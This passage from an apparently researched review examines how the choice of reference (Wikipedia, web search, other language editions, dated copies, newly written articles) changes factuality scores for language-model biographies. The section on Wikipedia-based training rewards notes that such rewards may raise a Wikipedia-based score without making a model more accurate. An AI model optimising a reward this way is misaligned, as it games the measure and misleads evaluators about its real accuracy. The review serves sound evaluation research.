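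Models did best on people, organizations and events, giving both versions 38.7% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for consumer products. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers' repeated use of Wikipedia may partly explain the difference. They did not test this, and many other websites also repeat the biographical details of well-known people. The questions also depend partly on Wikipedia, because the researchers kept a question only if they found outside support for both versions, and they counted Wikipedia as outside support.

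### Matching people by how often they occur

To isolate the effect of having a Wikipedia page, an evaluator would need to pair people who have a page with people who have none but appear about as often in training text. FActScore's frequency measure is unsuitable for this matching because it uses page views, which people without a page do not have.

Measures of fame are also only weakly correlated with each other. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.335 between page views and the number of mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles for 35,868 subjects. Two groups with similar page views could therefore differ greatly in how much text describes them. *LMEnt* (2025) offers a better measure, the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer to a question. Accuracy on the question was more closely related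 to this number than to page views.

Fame affects models differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three levels of popularity by how many statements Wikidata has about them, and tested 200 from each. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37% on the least popular subjects to 48% on the most popular, but GPT-5.4's fell from 69% to 62%. GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects, so it may also have given more wrong details. Because precision can fall as fame rises, a simple comparison of scores by fame is hard to interpret.

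No published study appears to have matched people without a Wikipedia page, drawn from a national biographical dictionary, local newspapers or staff pages, with comparable people who have one. An evaluator could do this with OLMo 2, because its training text is searchable. The evaluator would pair people who lack a page with people from the same biographical dictionary who have one. The two people in each pair should have similar occupations and lifetimes, and their names should appear alongside the relevant facts about equally often in the training text.

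The evaluator would also have to decide whether to count passages from Wikipedia itself. If the count excludes them, people with pages have the article as an additional source, and any advantage in their scores estimates what the article contributes. If the count includes them, both groups have the same total, and an advantage would suggest that a model learns more from Wikipedia than from an equal amount of other text, perhaps because developers concentrate it late in training. Either way, the evaluator would have to check both groups against the dictionary, since one group has no Wikipedia articles.

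## Scoring the same biographies against a different reference

An evaluator can also score the same biographies against two references. Because the text is the same, any difference between the scores comes from the references or from how the verifier searches them. The most common alternative to Wikipedia is web search.

### How web search replaces Wikipedia

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a scoring procedure from 2024, splits an answer into claims much as FActScore does. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name, and drops claims irrelevant to the request. The model then searches Google for evidence and judges whether the results support each remaining claim.

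*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) simplifies the procedure. It extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove, so opinions and advice don't count, and uses each claim directly as a search query. A verifier then reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. VeriScore omits SAFE's relevance check because Song and colleagues found that the check also removed claims worth checking.

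Both procedures can combine precision with a simple measure of recall. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer, then:

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims per answer among the models under test, so a model's F1@K depends on which other models the evaluator includes. Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies at 44.2% with *K* = 5 and 33.1% with *K* = 29. Precision does not depend on *K*, so it is better for comparing references.

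Web search also leaves many claims undecided. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from several kinds of writing against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, as FActScore does.

VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses its procedure with saved documents instead of a live search, so the reference doesn't change between runs.

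### The same claims checked against the web and one article

Amatya and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They took biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, and by five versions they had trained with different methods for improving factual accuracy. They checked the claims against the web with VeriScore, then used the same verifier with the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The original model's precision was 35.1% against the web and 14.0% against Wikipedia. For the trained versions that wrote full-length answers, precision was also about 20 points lower against Wikipedia.

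The published averages are enough to estimate how the two sets of verdicts overlap. The original model made 27.6 claims per biography. The web supported 12.0 of them, the Wikipedia article supported 5.5, and the two verdicts agreed on 72.9% of claims. If both references support *b* claims, the verdicts differ on (12.0 − *b*) + (5.5 − *b*) claims:

17.5 − 2*b* = 27.1% × 27.6 ≈ 7.5, so *b* ≈ 5.0

The rest of the table follows from the totals.

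| Claims per biography | Article supports | Article does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web supports | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Web does not support | 0.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Total | 5.5 | 22.1 | 27.6 |

Wikipedia supports only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supports, while the web supports about nine-tenths of those that Wikipedia supports. (The totals imply support of 43% and 20%, higher than the published precision, which gives every biography equal weight. Biographies with fewer claims tended to score worse.)

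### Possible causes of the gap

Irrelevant claims are one cause. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained version responded that it had no information about him and added that garden designers consider climate and soil. Web search supports such claims, but an article about Suarez need not include them.

Amatya and colleagues had a language model identify irrelevant claims. Filtering these out lowered the original model's precision against the web from 35.1% to 28.3%. That 6.8-point drop is about a third of the 21-point gap between the references. It is probably too large, because human annotators who reviewed a sample confirmed only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

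Passage retrieval is another possible cause. A search program selected 25-word passages from the article by the words they shared with the claim, and the verifier received those passages. Passages this short can easily separate a fact from the name or date it depends on. Min and colleagues warned their annotators that confirming a person's age at death may require one sentence for the date of birth and another for the date of death.

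The automatic check also used only the subject's article, so the 14.0% measures support from that article, not from Wikipedia as a whole. The check would have missed facts on other pages, such as Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul*.

Searching all of Wikipedia can give results much closer to those from the web. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) replaced Google in SAFE with a search of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. Counts can correlate this strongly even if one version's are always much lower. The prompts also covered 38 general topics rather than obscure people.

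Amatya and colleagues repeated part of this test with a model that Huang and Chen had released. Its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher than the original model's when the biographies were checked against web search results, and 3.1 points higher when they were checked against all of Wikipedia. The choice of reference therefore made almost no difference to the gap between these two models.

Some rejections are mistakes by the automatic procedure. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a text does not always get a FActScore of 100% even when the reference is the text itself.

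To estimate such errors, two members of Amatya's team independently judged 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The table covers the claims on which they agreed with each other.

| Automatic verdict | Confirmed by both annotators |
|---|---|
| Supported by the web | 97% |
| Not supported by the web | 65% |
| Supported by the Wikipedia article | 76% |
| Not supported by the Wikipedia article | 78% |

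Applying these rates to the original model's claims gives a rough correction:

Web: (97% × 12.0 + 35% × 15.6) ÷ 27.6 ≈ 62%

Wikipedia article: (76% × 5.5 + 22% × 22.1) ÷ 27.6 ≈ 33%

The correction raises both figures and widens the gap between them from 23 to 29 points. It is approximate, because the sample combined all six models, had a deliberately balanced mix of verdicts, and excluded claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, it gives no reason to think the verifier's mistakes produced the gap.

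The annotators saw at most ten passages from each article, so they could not see facts that the search missed in longer articles. Even so, the main cause is probably that the articles omit much of what is on the web, although Amatya and colleagues did not measure omissions separately.

### Why a lower score does not rule out inflation

A model can score lower against Wikipedia than against the web even if training on Wikipedia inflates its score. In the four-cell formula, copied errors raise the score and omissions lower it, so a score can be much too low overall and still include credit for copied errors.

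Suppose a model makes 30 claims and 18 are true. Wikipedia supports eight of the true claims and two false ones that the model learned from it. The score is 10/30, or 33%, far below the 60% of claims that are true, even though it counts the two copied errors as correct.

Copied errors could exceed the 0.5 claims per biography, about 2% of all claims, that only the article supported. A copied error is in that group only if the web search failed to support it. If the search returned the Wikipedia article, or another site that repeats the mistake, both references would support the claim. For example, if the wrong birth year for Marta Ellingsen has spread to other websites, it would probably pass both checks.

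To measure inflation, an evaluator would also need a matched model trained without Wikipedia.

### The web is not an independent reference

Replacing Wikipedia with web search broadens the reference but does not remove Wikipedia from it. A search for a person's name often returns their Wikipedia article or a copy of it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found near-copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites in RefinedWeb, a training dataset whose developers had excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site.

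Wikipedia also depends on the web, because many editors write articles from web sources. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) gives the example of the Nobel laureate Donna Strickland, who at one time had no Wikipedia article because the web contained too little about her. A person with little web coverage may therefore be missing from both references. LLMpedia's second check reduced the dependence on Wikipedia by excluding the site and its copies.

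The web is also the main source of training text for language models. If a model has memorized a fan site's mistakes, checking its biographies against web search results can therefore mark those mistakes as correct. Web search mainly helps with checking facts that Wikipedia leaves out.

References are easier to compare when the correct verdicts are already known. In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) checked four sets of such claims, all on health and biomedicine, against evidence from Wikipedia, Google or PubMed, a database of medical research, and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. PubMed worked better for specialized claims and Wikipedia for everyday health questions. Amatya and colleagues had no correct verdicts for their biographies, so they could show that the score depends on the reference but not which score was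 closer to the truth.

### Training with rewards based on Wikipedia

The ranking of the trained models also changed with the reference, possibly because some had learned to agree with Wikipedia. Many training methods use a reward, a number that is higher for better answers, and adjust the model to produce answers with higher rewards. If the reward comes from Wikipedia, training may raise a Wikipedia-based score without making the model more accurate. Testing this explanation requires knowing where each method's reward comes from.

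- **FLAME**, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, has a model write several answers, ranks them by the share of claims that retrieved Wikipedia passages support, and trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst.
- **FactAlign** rewards whole answers and individual sentences for support in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021.
- **KnowRL**, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, rewards correct answers and also checks the facts in the model's reasoning against an external knowledge base. Amatya and colleagues report that it looks up Wikipedia pages by title.
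- **FactGRPO** is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), whose reward uses VeriScore and therefore web search.
- **FAITH** rewards agreement with short reference answers to factual questions.

The next table compares the models' precision on biographies. The last column describes the published result against Wikipedia.

| Model | Reward based on | Web search | Web search, irrelevant claims removed | Against Wikipedia |
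|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 14.0% |
| FLAME | Wikipedia | 33.8% | 29.4% | Above the original, not significantly |
| FactAlign | Wikipedia | 34.3% | 28.4% | No change in order reported |
| KnowRL | Partly Wikipedia | 28.1% | 23.7% | Significantly below the original |
| FactGRPO | Web search | 34.2% | 30.1% | Significantly above the original |
| FAITH | Short reference answers | 37.4% | 37.2% | Highest, but with very few claims |

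FAITH's lead means little, because its biographies averaged only 0.6 claims each. Among the models that wrote full-length answers, only FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the original model against Wikipedia, and its reward came from web search. FLAME's rise fits the idea that a Wikipedia reward helps, but may be due to chance. KnowRL's result is not a fair test of that idea, because the Wikipedia part of its reward relied on page titles, which ordinary questions don't include, so it gave almost no signal on long-form prompts.

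The rewards also changed the models very little. Most of the methods first train a model on example answers and then use the reward. This second stage changed precision by less than three points, and none of the differences was significant. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO's second stage for only about a tenth of the original number of steps.

Irrelevant claims are a more likely explanation for the changed order. Once the researchers removed them, FLAME and FactGRPO overtook the original model against the web too. These two methods may have lost less than the original model when true but off-topic statements no longer counted. Part of the reordering could also be chance, because FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO and the original model were all within 1.3 points of each other against the web before filtering.

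A Wikipedia reward could still distort a score. It favors claims that Wikipedia supports, including false ones, and discourages true claims that Wikipedia lacks. It probably works more by selecting among facts the model already stores than by teaching new ones. Lin and colleagues tested this with a small model, Llama 2 7B. Training it to prefer its own higher-scoring biographies raised its FActScore from 37.9% to 41.6%. Training it to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents lowered its score to 23.5%, even though those biographies scored 55.4%.

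FActScore both guided that training and measured the result. Scoring the same biographies against a reference that does not draw on Wikipedia would show how much of the 3.7-point gain was an improvement in accuracy.

### Wikipedia in other languages

Wikipedia's language editions differ in which people they cover and in how much detail. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rescored ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had already scored, using the subjects' articles from non-English editions, translated into English, as the reference. The estimates based on the French, Spanish and German editions were fairly close to the human scores, while those based on the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic editions were further off.

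The main reason seems to be article length. The error fell as articles got longer, roughly in line with their word count. The pattern held in a second test of 100 people per language, all of whom had long articles in the regional edition. Combining editions also helped. The European editions together gave almost the same scores as English Wikipedia, and the Asian editions together did better than any one of them alone.

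In both tests, "error" means disagreement with a score based on English Wikipedia. In the first, the score came from Min and colleagues' annotators, who had checked the biographies against English Wikipedia. The second used English Wikipedia itself as the benchmark. If the Korean article on a politician supports a true claim that the English one omits, the difference counts as an error by the Korean edition. Shafayat and colleagues therefore show that a short article is a poor substitute for a long English one, but not that English Wikipedia is more accurate.

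A different edition could also change the score for Marta Ellingsen's biography. If the Norwegian article contained the same facts as the English one and also mentioned the Holt Medal, the score would rise from 62.5% to at least 75%, although the biography would be no more accurate.

Long articles may also help a model learn. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) tested how well LLaMA completed facts in different languages. LLaMA's performance in a language had a correlation of 0.78 with the average number of the test's subjects mentioned per article in that language's Wikipedia. Languages with richer articles probably have more training text of other kinds too, so the correlation does not isolate Wikipedia's effect. But a detailed article can raise a score both by giving the model more to learn and by giving the verifier more evidence.

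### Copies of Wikipedia from different dates

Wikipedia changes constantly, so choosing it as a reference also means choosing the date of the copy. To test which version models predict best, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version.

Models trained on the Pile did best on versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. RedPajama, whose training text included a copy from March 2023, did best on versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training text predated 2023, because web crawls had supplied many older copies. So a developer who adds a recent copy of Wikipedia may still train a model mainly on older versions.

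van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the method to newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the model that Amatya and colleagues used, did best on articles from May 2019, although its training data ran to December 2023. For OLMo 2 7B, the date was September 2018.

These dates describe wording rather than knowledge. Van Adrichem and colleagues also estimated when each model's training data ended by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2022 there" with a past or future verb. Across 13 models, this estimate was off by about 10 months on average, while the estimate from Wikipedia versions was off by 2.7 years. The models had evidently learned from text later than the Wikipedia estimate suggests. The effect should be smaller for obscure people, whose articles change less than the heavily edited ones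 in the test.

Training on Wikipedia can lower a model's score instead of raising it if the copies it learned from are older than the reference. Suppose Marta Ellingsen's article gave her year of birth as 1931 until 2021, when an editor corrected it to 1932. A model trained mostly on copies from before the correction might answer 1931 and lose a mark against a reference from 2023.

Corrections made to Wikipedia after training could also help detect copying. An evaluator could score the same biographies against copies of Wikipedia from before and after the corrections.

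| Model's answer | Copy that gives 1931 | Corrected copy that gives 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Supported | Not supported |
| 1932 | Not supported | Supported |

In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, correcting every error after training would reverse the scores, giving the copying model 98% and the more accurate one 100%.

The evaluator would have to separate corrections from changes in the world. If the article on a politician names a new party leader, a model that gives the old one is out of date, but its answer was right when training ended. Corrected dates of birth are better test cases because the facts cannot change. The test would work best for errors that few other sites had repeated, since a model could learn a widespread error elsewhere. No published study appears to have scored biographies this way.

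### Articles newer than the model

An evaluator can avoid one kind of training overlap by using articles written after a model's training ended. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 100 Wikipedia articles that were created between March and December 2025 and had passed Wikipedia's review for "Good Article" status. They then asked research systems that search the web to write about the same subjects.

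Their main factual measure runs in the opposite direction from FActScore. It extracts facts from the Wikipedia article and checks whether the system's article contains them:

coverage = Wikipedia facts consistent with the system's article ÷ all facts extracted from the Wikipedia article

The best system, Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research, covered only 30.8% of the facts. Wang and colleagues also measured how often the systems' statements conflicted with Wikipedia. The rate was about 8% to 11% for most systems, but almost 25% for one based on GPT-4.1. The conflict rate is a better measure of accuracy than coverage, because a system that makes no mistakes can still have low coverage if it chooses different facts.

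New articles suit these systems because their task is to find and combine information, including information that appeared after training. The systems cannot have memorized the articles during training, but they could find them online, since all 100 were already public when the systems wrote their own. A fair test therefore also requires blocking their access to the reference articles.

New articles are much less useful for testing what a model has stored. A model without search can't have learned about an event that happened after its training ended, so a low score on an article about that event wouldn't show how well the model stores facts or how much it relies on Wikipedia.

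New articles about older subjects are more promising. If Marta Ellingsen had died in 1990 and had no Wikipedia article until 2025, a model trained before then could have learned about her from newspapers or botanical journals. It could not have copied the article, so any facts it got right would have come from other sources or a good guess. But people whose articles appear so late are usually obscure, and another language edition may have covered them earlier.

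Such a test also stops working once developers train on the new articles. Wang and colleagues plan to keep adding recent ones, but to compare models of different ages, an evaluator needs articles written after the newest model's training ended.
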